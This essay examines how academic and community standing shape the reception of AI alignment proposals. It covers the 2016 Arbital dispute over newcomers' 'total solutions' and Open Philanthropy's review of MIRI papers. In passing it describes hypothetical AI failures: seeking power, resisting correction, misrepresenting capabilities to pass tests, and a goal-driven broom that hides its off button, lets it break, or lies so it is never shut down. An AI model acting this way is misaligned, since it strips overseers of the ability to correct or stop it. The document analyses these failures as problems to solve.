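# How prestige and academic standing affect the reception of proposed solutions to AI alignment

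## Why a proposer's standing matters when a proposal cannot be tested

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their makers or users intend. Professors, laboratory staff, independent researchers and people with no tie to the field have all published proposals for doing this, and some have claimed to solve the whole problem with a single idea. Nobody can yet test most of these proposals on the systems they are meant for. So readers weigh the argument, but they also consider who is making it, how confidently, and whether that person seems to know what others have already tried.

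### What would count as a solution

The worry behind AI alignment research is that AI systems may seek power. Money, computing hardware and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system whose goals differ from what its makers intended may have reason to acquire them and to resist correction. In the opening essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "loss of control" for the extreme case, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither users nor designers intended, people fail to correct them, and humans end up sidelined or dead. He counts any such outcome as a failure on alignment.

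Carlsmith defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than human experts at practically every cognitive task. He considers the alignment problem solved if superintelligent agents exist, people can safely get the main useful work out of them, people have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and no loss of control has happened along the way. He distinguishes this from two other ways of escaping failure. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and they *handle* it if they build such agents but can use them safely only for restricted jobs, such as mathematics research.

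The definition is deliberately modest. It does not require a method that keeps working up to the most powerful agents anyone could build, or one efficient enough to keep pace with reckless competitors. It does not require permanent safety, or even safety for the next few decades, since a careless rival might lose control of its own system soon afterwards. It also does not require what Carlsmith calls complete alignment, meaning AI that fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. A classic argument for that last standard is that if nobody can contain or correct a superintelligence, its values have to be exactly right from the start, but Carlsmith does not take it for granted that containment and correction are impossible.

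Two readers can agree on every technical detail of a proposed method and still disagree about whether it solves the alignment problem, because one wants safe help from the first superintelligence and the other wants a guarantee of safety for the rest of history.

### What a proposal looks like, and where trials run out

Iterated amplification, devised by the researcher Paul Christiano, is an example of a proposal that cannot be fully tested. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a weak AI assistant. Engineers train a new assistant to imitate the team's answers, the person then works with copies of the new one, and the cycle repeats. If every round yields an assistant as trustworthy as the one before, the last could be far more capable than any person and still do what people want. Researchers can run early rounds on existing models, but they can only argue about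 whether the assistant would still be trustworthy after fifty rounds.

Many proposals are much less developed than this. LessWrong, a public forum dating from 2009, hosts a large part of the debate on alignment. In 2023 its moderators discussed how to cope with a wave of new users, in the thread under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, and one of them drafted a list of common failures in posts about AI. One was to make the AI do nothing. The moderator replied that this amounts to a very expensive rock, and that other people will go on building AI that does things. Another was to have the AI do something that sounds helpful as an English sentence, without explaining how to make a real system follow the sentence. The moderator added that at least one researcher might partly disagree with the reply to this one. A practised reader can raise objections like these in a minute, without an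 experiment, but proposals that survive them are harder to judge.

Proposals for aligning superintelligent agents cannot yet be tested on such agents, because nobody has built any. Carlsmith notes that humanity is, in his sense, avoiding the alignment problem for now, though perhaps not for much longer. Trials on today's models are evidence, but somebody still has to argue that the results carry over to a much stronger system. A good result would also be weaker evidence if it came from the kind of system people fear, because Carlsmith's list of rogue behaviours includes misrepresenting motives and capabilities and manipulating the training process, and a system that did either could pass a test it ought to fail. If a proposal failed when tried on a superintelligent agent, that failure might itself be the disaster the proposal was meant to prevent.

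A critic can check some claims without knowing or caring who the author is. These checkable claims are precise enough that a reader could soon show them to be wrong, for example by finding a gap in a proof or describing a case where a method breaks. Most alignment proposals contain a few such claims, along with much that cannot be checked this way.

### Two kinds of standing

Academic standing is a person's rank among researchers, as shown by their academic positions, publications, citations and prizes. Community standing is a person's rank among AI safety researchers and on their forums. An outsider here means someone with neither academic standing in AI nor community standing.

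A person's academic standing can differ greatly from their standing on LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky has no university degree, holds no academic post, and has few of the other credentials that a computer science hiring committee would look for. But he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that dates from 2000 and did early alignment research outside universities, and his essays on reasoning are LessWrong's founding texts. In 2023, when a LessWrong moderator advised newcomers on what to read before writing about AI, the list included his *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, together with Christiano's response, as a guide to the difficulties the field faces. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky's account of those difficulties is close to the standard one that others have to answer.

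The field's main venue gives its members privileges that other contributors lack. The LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, in October 2018. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) listed making it easier for new people to start such research as a core goal. According to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), some 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's posts to the site. Even excellent professional work on alignment was not enough to qualify someone for membership unless several existing members were excited about it. Nonmembers could submit posts to a review queue and were due a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also compute separate reputation scores from readers' votes, so part of a member's standing in the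 community is shown as a number.

Funding is another source of standing. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and credits itself with having jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security from 2015 onwards (Coefficient Giving 2025). A grant from such a funder pays for research, and other people also take it as a sign that somebody has looked at the work and thought it worth paying for.

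Standing matters because readers use it to judge a person's credibility, or how likely that person's claims on a subject are to be right. That judgment should depend on the subject. A Nobel Prize in chemistry should add little credibility to its holder's views on bridge design, and it is debatable how far a career in machine learning bears on the control of superintelligence.

A status effect is a change in how people judge a claim that comes from who makes it, with the content held fixed. The effect is hard to observe because a professor's proposal may get a warmer welcome than a stranger's simply by being better. Isolating the effect requires the same claim under two names. An experimenter can arrange this by varying the author's name, but it occurs only occasionally outside experiments.

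### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), went looking for such cases. Drawing on interviews that Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates, he found them saying repeatedly that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. The pattern showed up mainly in jointly written papers and in discoveries that two people had made independently, where the contributions are nearly the same. He named it the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. (Merton had leaned on Zuckerman's material so heavily, he repeated in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* in 1988, that the paper should have carried both their names.)

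Eminent authors get more attention, just as they get more credit. Merton cited a study in which psychologists based between 15 and 23 percent of their choices of what to read on who the authors were. He thought this habit reinforced itself, because readers who expect an eminent author's paper to be important read it with special care and so get more out of it. This could matter a great deal for a sketchy alignment proposal, since a patient reader can often supply missing steps that an impatient one would not bother to work out.

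Merton's most striking case is close to a controlled comparison. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, taking the author for a crank. Once the members learned who had written it, they found merit in the paper. This is one anecdote, and Merton acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees behave this way.

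### Screening, and what it costs

Much of the sorting happens before anyone judges an argument. Readers screen proposals, using easily checked signs such as credentials, tone or vocabulary to decide which to read closely. LessWrong's moderators apply stricter standards to newcomers' posts on AI because so many arrive. They compare a first post to an admissions essay and suggest that its author make the point clear in about three sentences. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, describes doing their own screening. This reader wants to give newcomers a chance, but has learned that a long, complicated post by a new user with no upvotes is usually written by a chatbot and a waste of time.

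An example with invented numbers shows why sensible people use credentials to choose which proposals to read. Suppose 1,000 alignment proposals appear in a year, 5 of them are useful, and a careful reading of each takes two hours. Reading them all would take 2,000 hours. Reading only the 100 whose authors have recognised credentials would take 200 hours, and 3 of those 100 are useful.

| Pile | Proposals | Useful | Useful share | Hours of reading per useful proposal |
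|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 400 |
| Passed the filter | 100 | 3 | 3% | 67 |
| Rejected by the filter | 900 | 2 | 0.2% | 900 |

The filter cuts the reading by nine tenths and makes each proposal the reader opens six times as likely to be useful, but it also discards 2 of the 5 useful ones. Finding those two would take 1,800 hours, most of a working year, and more than thirteen times as many hours per useful proposal as the pile already read. For one person with other work to do, that would be a poor use of time. The reader can stop there without being a snob, because credentials in this example do help predict which proposals are useful.

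Readers tend to use the same signs of standing to decide which proposals to read, so the whole field can miss a useful one. If three readers each have a 40 percent chance of missing a useful proposal and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they all check for the same credentials, the chance that all of them miss it stays at 40 percent, however many readers are added. The proposals lost this way all come from people without those credentials. Readers who rely on the filter don't learn its error rate, because they would have to read the proposals it screened out.

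The harm from neglecting a proposal because its author is obscure depends on how good the proposal was and whether someone else would have had the same idea. In other sciences, later experiments can eventually show that the obscure author was right. Merton's examples of neglected work include Gregor Mendel's papers on heredity and John Waterston's on the velocity of molecules, which the Royal Society rejected as "nothing but nonsense". A neglected alignment proposal may not be testable until the systems it was meant for exist, and by then it could be too late to use it.

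People who run the field's venues know about this tradeoff. One commenter under the Alignment Forum's FAQ described the site as a place where researchers can trust that everything they read will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives". Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a planned peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, want to reduce the effort of careful reading instead. In *An Alignment Journal*, they treat reviewers' attention as the scarce resource and plan to pay for it. They also plan to publish a reviewer's note with each accepted paper, describing its contribution and limitations. They list becoming "a status-chasing bottleneck" among the ways their project could fail.

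## The 2016 dispute over telling newcomers not to solve the whole problem

In mid-2016, two people who worked on alignment argued publicly about how to treat someone who offers a single idea that allegedly solves the whole alignment problem. They were commenting on an Arbital page of advice for newcomers, *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*. Arbital was a website for explaining technical subjects. Eliezer Yudkowsky created the page and wrote much of the site's material on alignment.

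### The advice

Yudkowsky observed that people new to the problem very often start by proposing a complete solution. This might be a simple design, a simple utility function (a formula that scores outcomes so the AI can pick actions that lead to high scores), a strategy for developing AI, one guideline for everyone to follow, or a large diagram of boxes joined by lines. Arbital's index of alignment topics includes some typical failures. For example, an AI told to make people happy might fill the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy.

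He admitted that he could not say what was wrong with an idea he had not seen, though he had "a strong prior against it". He advised newcomers to look over the known difficulties first, then pick one subproblem and add something nonobvious to what people knew about it. Someone who still believed in a broad approach could show exactly how it solved one clearly identified subproblem. He also advised newcomers to study why earlier proposals had failed, or to look for a flaw in one still under debate. Most proposals fail, so critics are usually right to assume that a proposal is broken or incomplete, even when its inventor believes it is a complete solution.

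He also said that a good first contribution should be stated so crisply that, if it is wrong, someone else could "shoot it down today", instead of everyone waiting 20 years to see what happens. An unknown student can meet this standard as well as a professor can.

The page also explains why newcomers get so little attention. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone in the field had already heard a dozen terrible "Total Solutions" and probably hadn't enjoyed discussing them. People who ignore a new one may just be tired, and they are unlikely to engage with anyone who doesn't show that they know the usual obstacles. Yudkowsky was still weary six years later, when he complained in *AGI Ruin* that people arrive with different ideas about why humanity would survive, and that some get loudly upset if he doesn't begin with the point they care about.

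This screens people by vocabulary, and a famous scientist can fail as easily as anyone else. But people mostly learned the vocabulary inside the community, and in 2016 it was not easy to learn from outside. In *AI alignment*, an overview he was still updating in January 2017, Yudkowsky (2015) conceded that the field had no good introductory article or survey paper. He sent beginners to Nick Bostrom's popular book *Superintelligence* and to a list of topics he described as out of date.

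### Where the "fifteen seconds" came from

To explain why people propose complete solutions, Yudkowsky cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes. According to Dawes, people find better solutions when they discuss a problem thoroughly before discussing any answers, but they seem more likely to skip that step as problems get harder. Yudkowsky joked that building a nice machine intelligence correctly on the first try must be very difficult, "since so many people solve it in the first 15 seconds". He had made the same joke in an older essay, *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, which reproduces the passage from Dawes's book *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*.

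Dawes got the rule from Norman Maier, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, who tested it with a role-playing exercise. Three workers of unequal ability rotate among three jobs on an assembly line. The most able worker, who is also the most dominant, likes rotating because it prevents boredom, and the least able goes along with it. An efficiency expert says that output would rise 20 percent if each worker stayed in the job that suited their ability. The players, one of them acting as foreman, have to decide what to do.

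Groups without special instructions immediately began arguing about productivity versus autonomy and boredom. Maier told other groups not to propose any solution until they had discussed the problem as thoroughly as possible. Those groups were much more likely to find a compromise in which the two abler workers swap jobs and the third stays on the easiest one. This raises productivity by 19 percent, almost as much as the expert promised. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay pointed out that these groups presumably did not get more time, so they spent a larger share of it on the problem.

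The evidence about very hard problems is weaker. Dawes was reporting his impression of groups he had led, and he said he had no objective criterion for judging how well they did.

*Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* (Maier, 1967) describes a study of leaderless groups of three or four people, in which Maier and a colleague counted the favourable and unfavourable comments on each solution. About 85 percent of the time, the group adopted the first solution to receive 15 more favourable than unfavourable comments, regardless of its quality. Better ideas raised later had little chance of serious consideration.

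Maier's work supports thinking about alignment for longer than 15 seconds, but not starting with a subproblem, which is separate advice. It also has little bearing on a newcomer who has studied the problem for years before proposing anything. The mechanism he found could affect an established field too, because researchers who settled early on one way of dividing up a problem may give little thought to a better one later. Maier also noted that people who disagree about solutions often turn out to be solving different problems, and the critic on Arbital raised a very similar objection.

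### The critic's objections

Surviving copies of the exchange omit the commenters' names. The critic was probably Paul Christiano, who devised iterated amplification, and the person defending the page was probably Yudkowsky. The defender treats act-based agents as the critic's own approach, and Christiano was working on an approach of that name at the time. Christiano (2015) had also complained about Arbital in an earlier signed comment, objecting to a page that gave arguments only for a claim and finding it awkward to disagree on the site. Because this evidence is circumstantial, this section calls the two commenters "the critic" and "the defender".

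If the critic was Christiano, he was already familiar with MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that he had been developing mathematics that came out of a November 2012 workshop.

The critic agreed with the page that people new to alignment might not know what others had done, and so might duplicate earlier work or fall short of it. But he worried that the page, and MIRI's communication more broadly, risked sounding condescending. He thought this mattered little in the context of the page but more elsewhere. He thought the words "most of the respect in the field" were especially unwise when talking to people with "significantly more academic credibility" than almost anyone working on controlling AI. He wrote that the page might suit a random person on LessWrong, but probably not a machine-learning researcher meeting the problem for the first time.

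So he wanted people with different standing to be treated differently, for two reasons. First, he thought the wider research community knew quite a lot more than MIRI about how to do good research. That is a reason to give its members' ideas more credibility, at least on questions of method. Second, the field could lose established researchers' help by alienating them. That is a good reason to be polite to them, but it has no bearing on whether a particular professor's proposal would work.

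Neither commenter had data on how machine-learning researchers would react, but some researchers did take the alignment problem seriously, and their support could have been lost. According to a commenter under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a 2016 survey asked people in AI about the problem as the computer scientist Stuart Russell had described it. In that survey, 39 percent called it important, and 33 percent thought it harder than most other problems in the field.

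The critic described the situation as roughly symmetrical, with MIRI and mainstream researchers each ignoring the other because the other ignored them. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* recounts a similar observation by the economist Robin Hanson about small groups with counterintuitive beliefs. Insiders develop their own language, and sceptical outsiders don't bother to learn it, so they attack the general plausibility of the belief instead of the insiders' specific arguments.

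The critic thought Arbital's format made things worse. Its pages had no bylines and read like a consensus, so a reader annoyed by a page could only be annoyed at Arbital itself.

His most important objection was that the advice took MIRI's way of dividing the problem for granted. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, has headings such as decision theory and logical uncertainty, which is about how to reason about facts that logic already settles but nobody has had time to work out, such as a distant digit of pi. The critic had in mind other approaches, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want by watching what they do, and act-based agents, which try to do what their users would want at each step instead of pursuing a distant goal. He said such approaches do break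 into parts, but the parts don't match MIRI's, so they look like attempts to solve everything at once to anyone using MIRI's list.

He asked his readers to imagine a community that thinks of AI safety as a list of things a robot might do wrong, such as hurting someone, offending someone or stealing something. A visitor tells them that they need a better account of logical uncertainty. They are baffled, so the visitor lays out a long agenda that he believes solves alignment. They reply that they don't know what to make of it and suggest that he start with a subproblem, like preventing robots from physically injuring people.

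This comparison is a good one because MIRI corresponds to the visitor, though the critic called it unfair. MIRI's researchers would have had a serious reason to refuse the request. Arbital's own index has an entry for "nearest unblocked strategy", the worry that if an AI's preferences are patched to rule out one bad solution, it will find a similar one that the patch doesn't cover. On that view, patching a robot to prevent injuries, then offence, then theft could produce a long list of patches without making the robot safe.

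### The reply

The defender agreed that the page was "problematic in present form" and thought Rob Bensinger of MIRI should probably rewrite it. He had already made a couple of edits and removed some of the language the critic disliked. The words about respect do not appear in the surviving version.

But he stood by the page's purpose. He said the page was trying too hard to rescue people who try to solve the whole problem in 15 seconds with one simple trick, "a class which unfortunately includes a number of prestigious people". He saw little he could do about the tone except pretend that the page was addressed only to outright cranks. He then asked how the critic would handle these "15-Second-Solvers, possibly ones with high status", and whether the field should just accept that it would always have them, but the critic's comments contain no answer.

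The defender named none of these prestigious people, so nobody can check the remark. He was writing years before Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, each proposed a way to keep advanced AI under control. If the remark was true, academic standing is a poor guide to who will make this mistake. A version of the page addressed only to cranks would also fail to reach the professors who needed it, because they would assume it was meant for somebody else.

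He was more lenient about the critic's own work. He worried that the critic claimed to solve too much with too simple an idea, act-based agents, but the critic had made the idea specific enough to criticise and, as far as he knew, had not thought of it in 15 seconds. "Building a persistent edifice and defending it in detail is fine," he wrote. So he objected to haste and vagueness but could accept an ambitious proposal, though a newcomer would not guess this from the page's title.

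It's hard to say whether the critic's standing helped him. The defender's stated reasons were good ones and concerned the work, but he could give them because he knew the work well enough. He might have made the same allowance for a stranger with an equally detailed proposal, or the stranger might never have found a reader who got far enough to see the detail.

### An off switch for a broom

The critic also asked what starting by criticising a proposal would mean in practice, and whether anything in MIRI's agenda was in a state where a newcomer could find flaws in it. MIRI's existing results seemed to him only tangentially related to safety, and he thought it was a bad idea to tell someone who cares about controlling AI to critique a result on logical uncertainty. The defender suggested utility indifference as a proposal to criticise.

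Utility indifference is an attempt to solve what Arbital calls the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that lets people shut it down even though a shutdown interferes with its goals. MIRI's talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* uses Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom as an example of a machine with a goal. The broom's program predicts the results of possible actions and picks the action with the highest score it can find.

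Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broom scores 10 points for filling a cauldron. Mickey has a button that stops the broom, and there is a 30 percent chance that he will press it before the cauldron is full. Hiding the button would take time and lose the broom 1 point. What the broom does depends on how many points it gets for being stopped.

| Points for being stopped | Leave the button alone | Hide the button | Press the button itself | What the broom does |
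|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 | Hides the button |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 20 | Presses it at once |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | Has no reason to hide it |

If the broom gets 0 points for being stopped, leaving the button alone is worth 7 points on average (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0), so the broom hides it. If it gets 20 points, it would rather be stopped than do its job. Utility indifference sets the points for being stopped equal to the broom's expected score if nobody presses the button, which here is 10. The broom then expects 10 points whether or not Mickey presses the button, and hiding it would only lose the broom a point. This holds whether Mickey is 30 percent or 90 percent likely to press it.

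The slightly stronger claim that a broom scored this way will keep its off button working is false. Suppose the wire to the button is fraying, and mending it would take time worth 0.1 points. The broom scores 9.9 if it mends the wire and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the wire break. If using the wire to tie up a leaking bucket would save half a point, it would do that too, for a score of 10.5. The score also gives it no reason to avoid making a second broom with no button, if that got the cauldron filled sooner.

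That refutes the larger claim in a few lines of arithmetic, regardless of who made it. The smaller claim, that finishing its job gives the broom no reason to stop Mickey from pressing the button, still holds. The next person to work on the problem also knows that the broom needs a reason to keep the button working. Giving it extra points for a working button would raise new questions, because the broom might maintain the button but lie to Mickey so that he never wants to press it.

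This is what Yudkowsky was asking newcomers for, and it gives the critic the example he requested. It doesn't fully resolve the critic's worry about relevance, because the arithmetic applies to a machine that maximises a score exactly as the broom does. Whether a trained neural network would behave like that is a separate question, and a machine-learning researcher might reasonably want to start with it.

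### When a subproblem is a fair request

Asking a newcomer to start with a subproblem is most useful when almost any approach would have to deal with it. For example, people will want to be able to stop an advanced AI whether its designers began with decision theory or inverse reinforcement learning. A reader can reasonably expect a newcomer with a grand scheme to explain what happens when someone tries to turn the AI off. If the newcomer can't, the reader has learned something about the scheme in ten minutes, without having to accept or reject the rest.

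The request is much less fair when the subproblem only comes up within the established approach. Logical uncertainty matters a great deal to someone who wants a mathematical theory of ideal reasoning, but someone training act-based agents may think that such a theory isn't needed. Telling them to work on logical uncertainty first would then amount to telling them to adopt the established approach. Any result they produced would count as progress on MIRI's agenda, and their reason for doubting that agenda would go unexamined.

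The simplest remedy is to let the newcomer choose the subproblem, as long as they explain why their approach has to solve it and what would show that it had failed. Yudkowsky came close to this on his page when he invited people with broad approaches to show how they solved one crisply identified subproblem, but he didn't say who should identify it.

But even a fair subproblem can hide the main difficulty. The broom's designer removed its reason to fight the button, but the resulting broom lets the button break. Parts of a solution can work separately but fail when combined, and somebody has to think about the whole problem to notice. The defender said that MIRI's technical agenda was never meant to be a complete solution to "building AGI without getting killed" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). That was a fair defence of the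 agenda, but it also meant that the subproblems MIRI offered newcomers did not cover the whole problem.

### Productive mistakes

Adam Shimi (2022), writing for the AI safety company Conjecture, gave a reason to welcome proposals that are probably wrong. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, he said he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal, yet he thought the field was making progress. He pointed out that Copernicus's model of the planets did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. He took his title from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". The conjecture the two men formulated later became the route to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

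Shimi also borrowed a habit from the investor Paul Graham. When Graham hears a lame-sounding idea for a company, he asks how it could grow into a great success, and treats finding an answer as his own job. Shimi read alignment research the same way. For instance, he doubted that anyone would build AI modelled on the brain before other kinds arrived, but he valued Steven Byrnes's work on aligning such AI because it brought results from neuroscience into the field.

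Shimi's historical examples are less helpful than they look, because he chose them knowing how they turned out. He expected most attempts to be garbage, and a reader in 2022 could not tell which ones would resemble Copernicus's. Graham's habit also requires the reader to do some of the proposer's work, and people who have already read a dozen Total Solutions are the least likely to do it. Utility indifference does qualify as a productive mistake, but largely because its inventors stated it precisely enough for others to see where it failed.

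The researchers Shimi praised were also a fairly select group. He wrote that they all understood the fundamental problems of alignment, and he was discussing work on the Alignment Forum, which restricts membership. So he was being charitable to people who had already passed the test Yudkowsky set for newcomers, which was to show that they knew the usual obstacles.

Past that point he was more welcoming than Yudkowsky was on his page. He wanted "new weird takes", and he disliked the popular question of which alignment researcher you would most want ten copies of. He argued that any single approach to a problem has diminishing returns, so the field needs people who approach it differently. On that view, a researcher who knows the standard difficulties but rejects the standard list of subproblems would be useful, though a tired reader could easily mistake them for a 15-Second-Solver.

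## Open Philanthropy's two verdicts on MIRI, 2016 and 2017

In the same year as the argument on Arbital, Open Philanthropy was trying to judge the quality of MIRI's own research to decide how much money to give it. This put MIRI in much the same position as the newcomers on Arbital. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI's work didn't always fit an academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to assess it.

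### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four submissions that had been written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and had many conversations with the staff there. He, two colleagues and the advisers then spent a day comparing impressions.

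Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) omits the reviewers' names, but the reviewers knew the papers were MIRI's. One mentioned having looked at two or three other MIRI papers, and another quoted MIRI's website. Nobody reviewed the same papers under a famous professor's name, so the reviews cannot show how much MIRI's lack of academic standing counted against it. They do show what qualified people praised and criticised when asked to look closely, which is more attention than most outsiders ever get.

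### What the papers were about

Four of the five pieces dealt with logical uncertainty, which the critic on Arbital thought only tangentially related to safety. One external reviewer illustrated the problem with a digit of pi so far along that nobody knows it. In standard probability theory, the chance that this digit is 7 is either 0 or 1, because the answer is fixed. A sensible person who can't calculate it would say about 1 in 10, and would want the probabilities of the ten possible digits to add up to 1.

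*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, gave an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and eventually makes them respect logical relations like that one. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant and two colleagues, is about learning from patterns. For example, a forecaster who has seen enough digits of pi should come to think a distant digit is as likely to be a 3 as a 5. This is difficult because longer calculations take longer to finish, so the forecaster has to keep learning while the answers arrive later and later.

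Vadim Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft. MIRI also submitted a new result, logical induction, which it had not yet written up and which it asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper was about software that reasons about itself. A program might install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version would have to do the same for its successor, so the original program must be able to trust proofs made by a program much like itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system that can handle ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

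Fallenstein and Kumar dealt with this with a tower of assumptions. A program that assumes the existence of ten enormous infinite sets, which mathematicians call inaccessible cardinals, can accept the proofs of a successor that assumes only nine, which can accept the proofs of one that assumes eight, and so on. They built this into HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software. As far as the external reviewer knew, nobody had built a tower of any desired height in a general-purpose system of this kind before.

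### "Technically nontrivial, but unimpressive"

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' opinion of the work that way. The notable exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-checking software. Its external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews.

The paper on delayed answers did worst. One of its two external reviewers in Open Philanthropy's collection thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and another month or two to write a correct proof. One reviewer said MIRI should have used an existing framework for learning with delays, while the other thought the setup was too new to build on anything. Even specialists found it hard to judge how much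 the paper had achieved.

Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the work under review, taken together, was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

They also doubted that success would make AI safer. They generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems was crucial, and there was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, so this objection looks at least as strong now as it did in 2016.

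One adviser explained the doubt in a review of *Inductive Coherence*. A real system has to act after a limited amount of computation, but the algorithm only guarantees good probabilities eventually. Before that point, it could assign certainty to something it had not proved and still satisfy the paper's definition. A system that missed some patterns could still be safe, as long as its probabilities reflected its uncertainty. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to overestimate how well things will go.

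Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, answered this in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first. Someone who shares both views could accept most of the reviewers' criticisms and still want MIRI to continue.

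Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after rejecting a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It thought its judgment might be wrong, partly because MIRI had worked on the problem for many years when few others did. Christiano had thought about these topics longest of the four advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and wanted more people in the field who thought differently from the rest.

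Open Philanthropy considered any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year defensible, and chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It therefore chose the amount partly to inform other people about MIRI's standing.

### The complaint about MIRI's manner

Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that its way of talking about alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It added that unprofessional behaviour by MIRI staff had created similar risks. The critic on Arbital had raised a milder version of this worry, saying that MIRI risked sounding condescending.

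The grant page gives no example, quotation or survey to support these claims, and it introduces each one with "We believe" or "We also feel". Open Philanthropy's advisers worked among machine-learning researchers and may have heard such complaints themselves, but a reader can't tell how many people made them.

The reviews provide little support either way. One professor wrote that MIRI's researchers were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was quite enthusiastic about the general area they were working in. Another reviewer called the paper on self-checking software exceptionally well written. But these comments concern technical papers, while Open Philanthropy was worried about how MIRI talked about the dangers of AI. Another anecdote comes from later in 2016, when an academic from outside AI commented under MIRI's fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum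 that respect for MIRI's work was steadily rising in universities.

Open Philanthropy claimed that MIRI's manner drove people away from the alignment problem, which would also have made it harder for other researchers to find colleagues. Even if Open Philanthropy was right, this would not show that MIRI's papers got worse reviews because of its manner.

### Predicting a bad review

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict the results. He estimated the chances that external reviewers would call each paper bad, "meh" or good, and warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers.

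| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Clear enough, but not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* (delayed answers) | 35% | 57% | 8% | A small result, with gaps in the proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar (self-checking software) | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |

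He correctly predicted the reviewers' general reaction. He expected most of them to find the mathematics in *Inductive Coherence* correct but not obviously hard, and to be unsure what problem it solved. One professor said almost exactly that. He also expected reviewers to complain that the paper on delayed answers ignored obvious simplifications, and they did.

His clearest miss was the paper on self-checking software, which he gave only a 10 percent chance of a good reception. This doesn't make him a poor forecaster, because if the four papers' chances were independent, by his estimates there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one would do well, though he expected it to be a different one.

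He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One external reviewer reported several problems with the proofs in the paper on delayed answers and said the results could not be considered established, though they could probably be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The correctness of the proofs was a checkable claim in the sense used earlier, and the merit of the objection did not depend on the reviewer's academic standing.

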